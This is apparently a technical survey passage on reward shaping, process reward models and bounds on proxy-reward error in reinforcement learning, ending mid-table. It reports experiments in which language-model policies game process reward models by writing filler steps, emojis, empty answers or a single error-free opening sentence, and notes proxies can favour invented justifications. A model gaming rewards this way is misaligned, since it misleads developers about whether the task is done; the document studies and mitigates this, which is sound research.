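In three grid worlds, with rankings from GPT-4 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, score differences led to faster learning and higher final returns than either direct scores or the environment's own reward. With two weaker language models, no method learned the two worlds that had locked doors. Repeating the questions can help when the errors are random. In the hardest world, artificial rankings that were only 60% accurate supported almost optimal policies once each pair had enough repeated answers, because the random errors averaged out. Repetition would not correct a language model that consistently misjudges a certain situation.

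Müller and Kudenko's system meets the theorem's conditions because it keeps the task reward and uses the fitted score only as a potential. A small vision-language model receives two images from the agent's experience and a short description of the goal, and picks the image that shows more progress. A network learns the potential from these choices. Müller and Kudenko tested the system on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each, and measured the discounted return under the sparse task reward.

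Their most informative comparison is with a version of an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, that adds a score learned from image comparisons directly to the same task reward. The direct score helped about as much as the potential in opening a window and opening a microwave, but it interfered with learning a good policy for pressing a button, turning on a burner and switching on a light. The potential outperformed the sparse reward alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the two where the image comparisons were no better than chance.

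The comparisons were often inaccurate, scoring between 47.7% and 75.3%, while always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. On the four tasks that used one of the two vision-language models, that model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed. Swapping the images would expose this bias, but asking again in the same order would not correct it. Even so, on the button task, a potential built from comparisons with 59.4% accuracy led to faster learning than a hand-written dense reward.

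Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with artificial labels of known accuracy and trained 20 policies at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Accuracy of 60% or more clearly sped up learning. When every label was wrong, the agents still learned the task, which is consistent with the theorem. They tended to start worse than agents trained on the sparse reward alone but ended up ahead of them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading shaping may make exploration more efficient. If so, an improvement over the sparse reward isn't enough to show that a model's scores are informative, and a control run with random or reversed labels would be a better test.

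### When the potential changes during training

Müller and Kudenko keep retraining the potential as the agent reaches new states, but the original proof assumed a fixed Φ. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, addressed this limitation. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the shaping term becomes

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The next step subtracts Φₖ₊₁(s′), so the sum still telescopes. According to Bahrpeyma, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds throughout an endless run, or, if runs end, the terminal potential must be fixed, normally at zero.

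If the code instead uses one version of the potential throughout each step and updates it between steps, the sum keeps the term γ^(t+1) [Φ_old(s′) − Φ_new(s′)]. The same term is left over in the subgoal problem, since switching subgoals is one way of changing the potential. An occasional update may do little harm, but an agent that can influence when updates happen, or what they change, could exploit this term.

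Many learning algorithms, including the one Müller and Kudenko use, store old transitions and train on them repeatedly. Their code recomputes all the stored shaping rewards whenever the potential changes. Bahrpeyma explains that this is sound at any one moment because every shaping term uses the current potential for both the state left and the state reached. If only the value for the state reached were updated, the terms would no longer cancel.

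Even with recomputed rewards, the value network has to adjust its estimates each time Φ changes. Under shaping, the value of an action in state s equals its value for the task minus Φ(s), so each update to Φ shifts the correct values in that state by Φ_old(s) − Φ_new(s). The shift is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best, but the network may not learn it evenly across actions. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem doesn't cover this part of training.

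The model should also score states, not actions. If the potential also depends on the action, the shaped value of each action is off by a different amount, so choosing the highest one can select the wrong action. The developer then has to add the potentials back before comparing actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that failed. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward into a potential over states, actions and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. They proposed instead reducing the shaping reward to zero by the end of training. This could also be used with an unrestricted reward program, but the agent would then need enough training on the task reward alone to unlearn whatever it learned from the program.

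### A capped bonus that relies on the time limit

A developer may prefer to give a lasting bonus for reaching subgoals, since potential-based shaping later subtracts the reward it adds. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) tries to make such a bonus safe by limiting its size. Its agents follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" in a grid world that rewards only the finished task. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball". Another, trained on successful episodes, predicts which simpler instructions are relevant to the task. The agent gets a bonus λ the first time it completes each relevant instruction in an episode.

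If the episode succeeds, the final reward subtracts all the bonuses, scaled up to allow for discounting, so the return is exactly what the task reward alone would give. If the episode fails, the agent keeps the bonuses. Subtracting them after failures too would also preserve the optimum, but every failed episode would then have a return of zero, which could undo much of the gain in learning speed.

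The bonuses from a failed episode then have to be worth less than an optimal success. In the worst case, the success comes at the time limit H and the failed episode collects a bonus for all n simpler instructions. This gives the bound

λ < γ^H r_H / n,

where r_H is the task reward for success at step H. In one of their environments, H = 128, n = 36, r_H = 2 and γ = 0.99, so λ has to be below 0.015. A developer who knew that the best policy always finishes within 20 steps could raise the limit to 0.39, about 25 times as much, because earlier success also earns a larger reward there. Without such knowledge, the safe bonus may be too small to help.

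The proof also assumes that the best policy always succeeds. Suppose success is worth 1. Policy A succeeds 50% of the time and earns no bonuses when it fails, while policy B succeeds 49% of the time but completes one simpler instruction whenever it fails. A has the higher expected task reward, 0.50 to 0.49. With the bonus, and ignoring discounting, B gets 0.49 + 0.51λ, which is higher than 0.50 if λ is above 0.02. When success is uncertain, no positive λ is safe for every pair of policies, because their success rates could be even closer. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it leaves every difference in return unchanged.

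ELLA sped up learning in most of the six environments, with three runs per method in each. It didn't help when the simpler instructions were nearly as hard as the task, and it helped only marginally when there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions. ELLA also needed an accurate detector of completed instructions. It did as well with 2,000 training examples for the detector as with 15,000. With only 100, the detector was 66% accurate, and the bonuses were too noisy for the agent to learn properly.

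### What the guarantee costs

All these guarantees require the task reward during training. In a simulator, this reward is often a short success test. On a real robot, measuring it may require a sensor or a person, which is why Tan and colleagues replaced it with a learned estimate. A chatbot whose objective is known only through preferences may have no task reward to add a potential to. Shaping a reward model's score instead would preserve that score's optimum, including any mistakes in it.

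The other drawback is that learning may take too long. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can delay learning by any amount, for instance by steering exploration away from useful states. Suppose a language model gives a dead end a score of 0.9, and γ = 0.99. Entering the dead end from a state with a score of 0 adds 0.891 to the reward. Each step spent there then subtracts 0.009, so after 69 steps the discounted total is still about half of the initial 0.891. An agent that learns from short stretches of experience will favor the dead end until its value estimates account for the later penalties.

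Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora showing that, for simple learners that keep a table of values, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero. This holds if the learner chooses actions using only the differences between their values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and the learner has to correct any errors in it through experience. The equivalence holds less closely for neural networks. Bahrpeyma also reports an experiment in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well such a network learned, although in theory it should make no difference.

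A developer can limit this risk by running the same training with c = 0 and comparing the task return after the same number of steps. If the shaped run has a lower return, a smaller c or a different scoring prompt may help. Trying several doesn't put the objective at risk, because every version has the same optimal policies as the task reward.

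## Combining a process reward model with a verifiable final answer

Potential-based shaping needs a task reward during training. For maths problems with known answers, this reward is easy to compute, because a checker can give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. But this reward doesn't show which steps in a long chain of reasoning were good, so developers often add a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step. The simplest combination trains the policy on the checker's reward plus α times the sum of the step scores, usually with γ = 1.

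Appending a line to a text is deterministic, so for each prompt the optimal policy always produces a chain with the highest total reward. Adding the process reward to the final-answer reward preserves the optimum if, for every prompt, only correct chains reach that total.

### A wrong answer with a higher total

Suppose the process reward model gives 1 to a good step and −1 to a poor one. A correct chain has four good steps, but the model scores them 1, 1, 1 and −1, the last by mistake. With α = 1, the chain's total is 2 for the steps plus 1 for the answer, or 3. A wrong chain has ten steps, nine scored 1 and one scored −1. Its total is 8 for the steps plus 0 for the answer, which is 5 more than the correct chain's total.

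For these two chains, any α below 1/6 ranks the correct one higher. But each further plausible step adds α to the wrong chain's total, so without a limit on length, no positive α is always small enough. Padding also raises a correct chain's total, so the chain with the highest total reward may be a correct answer padded with filler. Even then, with α = 1, the correct answer adds no more reward than one extra plausible step.

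In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on competition maths. Adding step scores to the checker's mark gave lower accuracy than the checker's mark alone, because the policy learned to write many tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one printed example, the process reward model gave meaningless steps scores of 0.12 to 0.20, and the return reached 146.42. Those scores are low but positive, so with α = 1, eight steps at 0.13 add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. Generated reward programs cause the same reward flooding when they include a bonus for walking.

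### Making the step rewards sum to zero

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2026) proposes two corrections. The simpler one, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the chain's mean step score from every step score. In the four-step chain the mean is 0.5, so the step rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. These sum to zero, so the chain's return is the checker's mark, 1. In the ten-step chain the mean is 0.8, so nine steps get 0.2, one gets −1.8, and the return is 0.

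Every chain, and therefore every policy, keeps its task return, so the policy ordering and the KL-regularised optimum are unchanged. This requires γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, the four corrected rewards add up to about 0.03, and that sum depends on where in the chain the poor step falls.

The correction that provides this guarantee also makes the step scores useless to an algorithm that uses only the total reward of each response, as GRPO does in its basic form. Such an algorithm trains exactly as it would with the checker alone, so the developer pays to run a second model that has no effect.

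To use the step scores, an algorithm has to credit steps separately, commonly by adding up the rewards from each step onwards. But GRM's guarantee doesn't extend to that kind of learner. Suppose the policy has written three steps, each scored 1, and can finish in two ways:

| Last step | Its score | Corrected reward for it | Checker's mark | Total from the last step on | Total for the whole chain |
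|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer has the higher return over the whole chain, but the wrong answer has the higher return from the last step onward. The last step changes the mean, which changes the rewards for the first three steps, and a learner that counts only rewards from the current step onward leaves out those changes. Forbes and colleagues' earlier version of GRM placed conditions on how a reward could depend on the future. Here they drop one of those conditions, which simplifies the method and still preserves the optimum for whole-chain returns.

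### Changing the totals but keeping correct chains on top

Any method that helps an algorithm like GRPO must change some chains' returns, but it can still aim to keep the returns of correct chains higher than those of wrong ones.

Gao and colleagues propose two methods, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero, so filler steps add no reward. A correct chain with several low-scoring steps can still get a lower total reward than a short wrong one. Delta drops the last step's score and gives each earlier step its own score minus the next step's, counting the dropped score as zero. The sum telescopes to the first step's score. In the example, the correct chain gets 1 for its first step and 1 for its answer, while the wrong chain gets only the 1 for its first step, however long it is.

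Delta always gives correct chains more reward than wrong ones if the scores lie between 0 and 1 and α is below 1, because a wrong chain then gets at most α and a correct one at least 1. If scores run from −1 to 1, the first step can outweigh the answer. With α = 1, a correct chain whose first step scores −1 gets 0, while a wrong chain whose first step scores 1 gets 1. Gao and colleagues found that both methods stabilised training for Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

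The second correction from Forbes and colleagues, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts the step rewards after the checker has marked the completed chain. At each step it uses a threshold U*, the highest total of step scores obtainable from that point, or zero if that total is negative. If the answer is correct, ADOPS raises the step's reward, if necessary, so that the rewards from there on total at least U*. If the answer is wrong, it likewise lowers the reward so that they total less than U* + 1. With the checker's mark included, every correct chain then gets at least U* + 1 and every wrong chain gets less.

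The published definition is unclear about whether U* covers all chains or only correct ones, but the correct chain scores higher in the example either way. If only the correct chain counts, U* is 2 at the start. The correct chain keeps its total of 3, and the wrong chain's first step loses just over 5, which lowers the chain's total from 8 to just below 3. If both chains count, U* is 8, the correct chain's total rises to 9, and the wrong chain's total stays at 8.

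So ADOPS requires the checker's verdict and the best step total available from each state. During training, a developer can only estimate that total from the chains sampled so far. The estimate needn't be exact, since any threshold shared by all chains for a prompt separates correct chains from wrong ones. An underestimate only leaves some correct chains ranked above others. A threshold that rises during training is riskier, because a wrong chain in a later batch could then receive a higher reward than a correct chain in an earlier one.

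Unlike GRM, ADOPS preserves only the optimum. It still ranks wrong chains with better step scores above other wrong chains. This ranking provides a training signal for an algorithm that learns from total reward, but it changes the KL-regularised optimum.

### The analysis of 84,000 recorded chains

Forbes and colleagues tested the rewards on the VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 chains for 5,750 exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each line of reasoning has a label of 1 or −1. For every prompt, they found the highest total, then counted the correct chains that scored below it (false negatives) and the wrong chains that reached it (false positives). The figures are percentages of all chains.

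| Reward | Correct, at the top | Correct, below the top | Wrong, at the top | Wrong, below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

Under the raw sum, 30% of the top-ranked chains were wrong. The 44.8% figure overstates the problem because it includes correct chains that ranked below other correct chains with more good steps. Those cases favour length without reducing accuracy.

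Delta's 13.5% false positives also need careful interpretation. If every recorded chain for a prompt is wrong, a wrong one automatically ranks first, even though an unrecorded correct chain might have beaten it. With labels of 1 and −1, a correct and a wrong chain can't tie under Delta, so when a wrong chain ranks first, every correct chain for that prompt becomes a false negative. There are about 15 chains per prompt, so the 0.6% false negatives can account for false positives of roughly 9% at most. The rest must come from prompts with no correct recorded chain. The labels are also harder on Delta than scores between 0 and 1 would be.

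The zeros for GRM and ADOPS confirm the algebra. GRM makes each total equal to the checker's mark, so it would get zero on any dataset, even with random step scores.

The analysis covers recorded chains and their labels, not a policy in training or the outputs of a trained process reward model. It shows that the raw sum gives some wrong answers the highest rewards, but not how quickly a policy would learn to produce them. Optimisation may also produce worse chains than any in the dataset. The work is a three-page extended abstract, and a longer version doesn't seem to have appeared.

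### What training does with uncorrected step scores

Summing is the worst way to use step scores, but other ways also fail. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), training on summed scores collapsed at the start. The paper instead values a chain by its lowest-scoring step, so adding filler can't raise the chain's value.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on problems from the AIME, a hard maths competition, with a process reward model as the only reward. In a run that used the Skywork model's score for the last step, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. They then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The average before training was 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from style.

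The other run scored each chain by its worst step, using a Qwen process reward model. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after writing one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which received a perfect score because it contains no error.

These runs had no checker in the reward, and the problems were so hard for the policy that a checker would have marked almost every answer wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the combined case. It reports training three Qwen models on easier competition problems with the worst-step method, with and without a checker's mark on 10% of the data. With a process reward model trained on human step labels, every policy eventually collapsed into empty or very short responses, which the reward model scored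 at about 0.65. The 7-billion-parameter maths model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Adding the checker didn't reliably delay the collapse, and in one run the collapse came earlier.

A rough calculation suggests why. Another policy in these experiments learned to write only a single correct opening step, which the process reward model scored at up to 0.99. Suppose this fragment scores 0.98. A full solution whose answer is always right gets its worst-step score plus, on average, 0.1 from the checker, so the fragment gets a higher reward whenever the solution's worst step scores below 0.88. If the checker graded every response, the full solution would get the higher reward at any worst-step score above zero. *Stop Summation* reports that the same 10% share reduced reward hacking and produced its best model, so how large a share is enough seems to depend on the process reward model.

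This collapse doesn't always happen. Gadetsky and colleagues also built a process reward model without human labels, using a language model's own probabilities that each step is correct. Both maths-specialised policies completed training on its scores alone with no sign of hacking, and the smaller one averaged about 4 points more over three benchmarks than with the checker alone. The third policy, a general-purpose model, did collapse, though later and into those sensible opening steps. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the unsupervised model's labels to train another process reward model with ordinary supervised training, the empty responses disappeared too, which suggests that the labels, not the training method, were the main cause. The policy still exploited the reward model, but by writing the whole solution as a single step.

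Group-normalised training is especially vulnerable to errors in the process reward model on hard prompts. If all the sampled answers are wrong, the checker gives each one 0 and only the step scores differ. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards then cancels α, however small it is. ADOPS doesn't prevent this, since it leaves differences among wrong chains. A reward can therefore have the right optimum and still train the policy only on the process reward model's scores for prompts the policy can't yet solve.

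### Scoring the reasoning only when the answer is right

A gate avoids that problem by using the checker's result to determine whether the learned score counts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026) reports that training directly on aggregated step scores raised those scores while the checker's scores stayed flat, and that gating the step scores by the checker's result reduced this effect.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, score the whole reasoning chain but count that score only when the final answer is correct. They trained a "thinking reward model" on pairs of chains that had both reached the correct answer, so it rates how clear and efficient the reasoning is. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets 0.8 + 0.2σ, where σ is the thinking score mapped to between 0 and 1.

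The paper claims that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies, and offers a proof by potential-based shaping. The potential of a partial response is its thinking score if the final answer will be correct, and zero otherwise. The shaping terms telescope to the score of the finished response. But the theorem requires the potential of a finished response to be zero, which would cancel the thinking reward completely. The thinking reward remains only because the proof violates this condition. The potential also depends on an answer that the policy hasn't written yet, so it isn't a function of the current state.

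The claim is too strong. Two correct responses with σ of 0.9 and 0.4 are equally good for the task, but the gated reward gives them 0.98 and 0.88, so only the first can be optimal under it. The gate does ensure optimum preservation. Every correct response gets at least 0.8 and every wrong one gets 0, so a policy that can produce any response does best with a correct one.

For policies that make mistakes, the gated reward can rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. A policy that is right 80% of the time with σ = 0.1 gets a gated reward of 0.656, while one that is right 70% of the time with σ = 0.9 gets 0.686. A policy's gated reward is always between 80% and 100% of its accuracy, so the best policy under the gated reward has at least 80% of the best achievable accuracy.

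Zhang and colleagues trained three models, and the gated thinking reward raised average accuracy on science and maths benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.9 points compared with the checker alone. Using a different process reward model with the same gate gave smaller gains of 0.2 to 2.8 points. These results don't depend on the failed proof, but they don't establish the theorem.

### When step rewards really come from a potential

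Kim and Yun (2026) make a similar argument more carefully in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that can check both a whole formal proof and each step in it (a "tactic"). In a successful proof, every tactic gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1.

Kim and Yun point out that the rewards along any one proof can be written as differences of a potential, by setting the potential to zero at the end and working backwards. This works for any sequence of rewards, including the bonus for walking in circles, so it can't guarantee that the original objective is preserved. A real potential has a single value at each starting theorem, but for the same theorem, a successful proof with five tactics would need a starting potential of −5 and a failed one with its first error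 at the third tactic would need 0.4. Kim and Yun explicitly disclaim any guarantee of optimality and use the potential only to interpret their design.

Their rewards are protected differently, because tactics earn positive rewards only in valid proofs, so a failed proof can't be rewarded for its length. Adding up the tactic rewards would favour longer valid proofs, but the training method never does this, and proof length stayed stable. With 64 attempts per theorem, one model proved 59.2% of the MiniF2F test problems, compared with 57.9% when training used only the whole-proof result. On ProofNet, a second benchmark, both versions proved 19.0%.

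Lean checks exactly whether each tactic is valid, but not whether it helps prove the theorem. In one failed attempt at an olympiad problem, the policy filled the proof with correct but unhelpful special cases, and only the tactic that finally produced an error got the larger penalty.

*HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) states the condition correctly. Its theorem for undiscounted runs of limited length sets the final potential to zero, so shaping leaves the policy ordering unchanged. The paper trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent. At each point, the controller chooses whether the agent should retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit. The experiments set all the potentials to zero and train only on the final task score, so they don't test whether shaping helps.

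The same construction works with a process reward model. The potential of a partial chain is the score of its latest step, and the potential of the bare prompt and of any finished response is zero. In the four-step example, the step rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −1. They sum to zero, as under GRM, but the choice of last step no longer affects the earlier rewards. From the last step on, the correct answer gets −1 + 1 = 0 and the wrong one gets −1, so a learner that counts only rewards from the current step onward now favours the correct answer.

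As with any potential-based shaping, the step scores shift the sum of all later rewards by the same amount whatever the policy writes next, so a learner that uses this full sum gains nothing from them. They can speed up learning only for an algorithm that evaluates a step partly by its estimate of the value a few steps later, before the final reward term cancels the earlier scores.

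## Bounding the loss when no exact relation exists

Most reward models and generated reward programs have no exact relation to the task reward. A developer can still bound the loss by knowing how large the substitute's errors are and how far training moves the policy from the behaviour used to measure those errors.

### From errors in the score to lost reward

In the one-step setting of RLHF, suppose that, after a shift that depends only on the prompt, the substitute is within ε of the task reward for every response. The optimiser picks the response with the highest substitute score. That score may be up to ε too high, and the score of the truly best response may be up to ε too low, so the regret is at most 2ε. The regret can reach this bound. For example, if two responses are worth 0.2 and 0 and the substitute scores both at 0.1, then ε = 0.1, and picking the worse response gives a regret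 of 0.2.

A KL penalty is the same under both rewards, so by the same argument, the loss in the penalised objective is at most 2ε. Over many steps, errors of ε per step can add up to ε/(1 − γ), so the regret bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200ε, which is often too large to be useful.

The harder requirement is knowing the error on every response. Developers usually know only an average over responses sampled from the reference policy. A second bound starts from that average and accounts for how the trained policy π reweights the responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

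average error under π ≤ √[(1 + χ²) × (mean squared error under the reference policy)].

Here 1 + χ² is the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses y. The χ² divergence is zero when π and π_ref are the same, and grows quickly as π concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The bound is called a coverage bound because it depends on how well the reference policy's responses cover those of the trained policy.

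### One overrated response in ten thousand

Suppose every response is worth 0, and the reward model scores them all 0 except one, which it scores 10. If that response has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference policy, the mean absolute error is only 0.001 and the mean squared error is 0.01. The table compares the bound with the actual average error for several policies.

| Policy | Probability of the worthless response | Average error | Coverage bound |
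|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Best-of-100 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 2 | 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| KL-regularised optimum, β = 1 | 69% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Unregularised optimum | 100% | 10 | 10 |

An unregularised optimiser always picks the worthless response. For that policy, 1 + χ² is 10,000, so the bound is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which equals the actual error. No better bound is possible from the mean squared error and the χ² divergence alone.

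The jump between β = 2 and β = 1 comes from the exponential in the KL-regularised solution. The worthless response has weight 0.0001 × exp(10/β), which exceeds the combined weight of all the others when β falls below about 1.09. In general, a single overrated response outweighs all the others combined when the overrating exceeds β times the logarithm of one over its reference probability. A developer who lowers β gradually may see almost no change in behaviour until that point.

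Nothing is lost in this example, because the other responses are worth 0 too. Suppose another equally rare response is worth 1 and gets the correct score. The figures in the table stay the same to the precision shown, but the unregularised optimiser now has a regret of 1. The uniform bound allows a regret of up to 10, since a shift of 5 leaves errors of +5 and −5.

A bound on regret must include the substitute's errors on the best policy's responses as well as the trained policy's, because the substitute may score the best policy too low. If the reference policy almost never gives the best responses, the coverage bound for them is very loose. An improvement over the reference policy is easier to guarantee, because the developer measured the error on that policy's responses.

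For best-of-n sampling, the developer can calculate a limit before choosing a reward model. Mroueh proves that the χ² divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so 1 + χ² is at most about n/2. Best-of-100 can therefore multiply the root-mean-square error by at most 7.1. In the example, the limit is 0.71 and the actual error is 0.10.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

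These bounds work with the scores directly, so in a problem with many steps they count harmless differences, such as potential-based shaping, as errors. STARC distances avoid this by first putting each reward into a standard form. The calculation has three steps.

1. Remove shaping and redistribution over next states. One way is to compute the table of gains relative to a fixed policy, as in the exact test.
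2. Divide the table by its size, for example the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This removes differences in scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two resulting tables.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version that ranges from 0 to 1. They first pick the smallest reward obtainable by shaping and redistribution, and in the last step they halve the Euclidean distance.

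The delivery robot shows what the distance captures. With parking as the fixed policy, the only nonzero entries are the returns of the direct and side corridors:

| Reward | Direct and side corridors | After dividing by size | Half the distance from the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.9, 0.729 | 0.777, 0.629 | 0 |
| With bonus of 0.2 | 0.9, 0.929 | 0.696, 0.718 | 0.06 |
| With penalty of 1 | 0.9, −0.271 | 0.958, −0.288 | 0.47 |

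The bonus makes the wrong route optimal and the penalty doesn't, yet the bonus is much closer to the task reward because the distance reflects the worst mistake in ranking any two policies, not only the choice of optimum. Under the bonus, a robot that takes the side corridor 97% of the time and otherwise parks ranks above one that always goes direct, even though its task return is 0.19 lower. Under the penalty, parking ranks above taking the side corridor 77% of the time and the direct route otherwise, even though the task return from parking is 0.77 lower, a difference equal to 85% of the range between the best and worst task returns.

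*STARC* (Skalse and colleagues) proves that this connection is general. Let d be the distance and "range" the gap between the best and worst task returns. Whenever the substitute ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, moving from π₁ to π₂ loses at most U × range × d in task return. There is always some such pair for which the loss is at least L × range × d. The constants U and L depend on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

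To get a numerical guarantee, a developer needs a value for U. The bonus alone shows that U is at least 3.6 for the robot with the distance used here, so even in this small problem a distance above 0.28 might guarantee nothing. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. Computing the distance requires the task reward, so a developer can't compute it for objectives known only through preferences. Not knowing the transition probabilities is less of a problem, because the developer can estimate the table in the first step from sampled transitions.

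Two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, remove shaping but not redistribution. EPIC (Gleave et al., 2020) adjusts each reward by averaging over states and actions drawn from a chosen distribution, without using the environment's real transitions. It then converts the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards into the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). DARD (Wulfe et al., 2022) does the same but uses real transitions. Both can assign a large distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way, as in the example of the robot that earned more when the door jammed.

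EPIC has a regret bound, but it grows with the size of the reward function, not with the range of achievable returns. If a reward contains large values that hardly affect which policy is better, the bound may exceed that entire range, in which case it guarantees nothing.

To compare the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. When all three distances used the Euclidean norm, STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Summing absolute values instead raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one choice of norms lowered EPIC's to 0.052. Regret was the loss from optimising fully for the wrong reward, so the correlations are only weak evidence about partly trained policies.

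The distance is much harder to estimate in a large environment. Skalse and colleagues tested it in Reacher, a simulated arm with an 11-dimensional continuous state. They added random potential-based shaping to a copy of the task reward and compared it with the original. The true distance between the two is 0, but the estimate was about 0.90, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimated distance from the task reward to a reward with a second, less important target was 1.26, to a random reward 1.38, and to the opposite of the task reward 1.71.

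The estimates are in the right order, so they could still help someone choose between candidates, but their sizes are unreliable. Noise seems to pull every pair towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest instead that the calculation turns all noise into extra distance, but the estimated distance to the opposite reward was too small. Anyone using a sampled distance should therefore run the same check, comparing the task reward with a shaped copy of itself. If that distance is 0.9, a candidate at 1.0 could be almost equivalent to the task reward.

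### Why a tiny change can switch the policy

A small distance limits lost return but doesn't guarantee similar behavior. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that the optimal policy can jump when the reward changes by an arbitrarily small amount. This happens when two actions are tied for best in some state, because adding any positive amount to the value of one makes it the only optimal choice. Xu constructs the reward that has this effect and shows that it differs from the original by at most (1 + γ) times the added amount.

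Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. If a policy chooses evenly among ten tied actions and one becomes slightly better, 90% of the policy's probability moves to that action.

Regret can stay small even when the optimal policy changes abruptly, because optimal values change smoothly with the reward. Xu gives the standard result that if no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). Switching between tied actions doesn't reduce task return, and switching between nearly tied ones reduces it only slightly. A policy loses a lot only if it takes an action that is much worse for the task, and a uniformly small error can't give such an action the highest value under the changed reward.

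The jump still matters if people care about something that the task reward leaves out. Suppose the task reward checks only the final answer to a maths problem. Sound reasoning and a justification invented afterwards then get the same reward whenever both end in the right answer. A substitute reward that scores the invented justification slightly higher could make the policy switch to it completely, with zero regret. Xu uses ties of this kind to explain failures such as spurious reasoning and ignored formatting instructions. A regret bound can't reveal this change, because it measures loss only by the task reward.

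Xu also proves that entropy regularisation removes the discontinuity but makes the policy more random. The KL-regularised solution likewise changes continuously with the reward, but the change can be very steep when the penalty is weak. If two responses have tied scores and are equally likely under the reference policy, adding 0.001 to one response's score raises its probability from 50% to 50.25% when β = 0.1, and to 99.995% when β = 0.0001.

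### Staying close to familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn the coverage argument into a training objective. They assume that the substitute and the task reward have a positive correlation ρ over the states and actions that a starting policy visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable substitute for short commuting times under ordinary human driving. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the slip roads wait indefinitely.

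Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy that does only things the starting policy sometimes does,

gain in task reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in substitute reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The χ² divergence compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. The proof uses the same Cauchy-Schwarz step as the coverage bound, applied to the part of the substitute that doesn't vary with the task reward.

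The overrated response shows how the two terms work against each other. When the extra response worth 1 is included, the correlation is about 0.10. Moving all probability to the worthless response raises the substitute by 99.5 standard deviations, and the square root is also 99.5. The guaranteed gain is therefore about zero, despite the large increase in the substitute score.

The right-hand side is zero for the starting policy, so a developer who maximises it should get a policy that is no worse than the starting one, but it may be no better. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. Estimating the correlation also requires at least a sample of behaviour scored by the task reward.

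They tested the idea in five settings with a known or simulated task reward. In the chatbot setting, a larger reward model stood in for the task reward. The table gives median task reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Starting policy | Substitute, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
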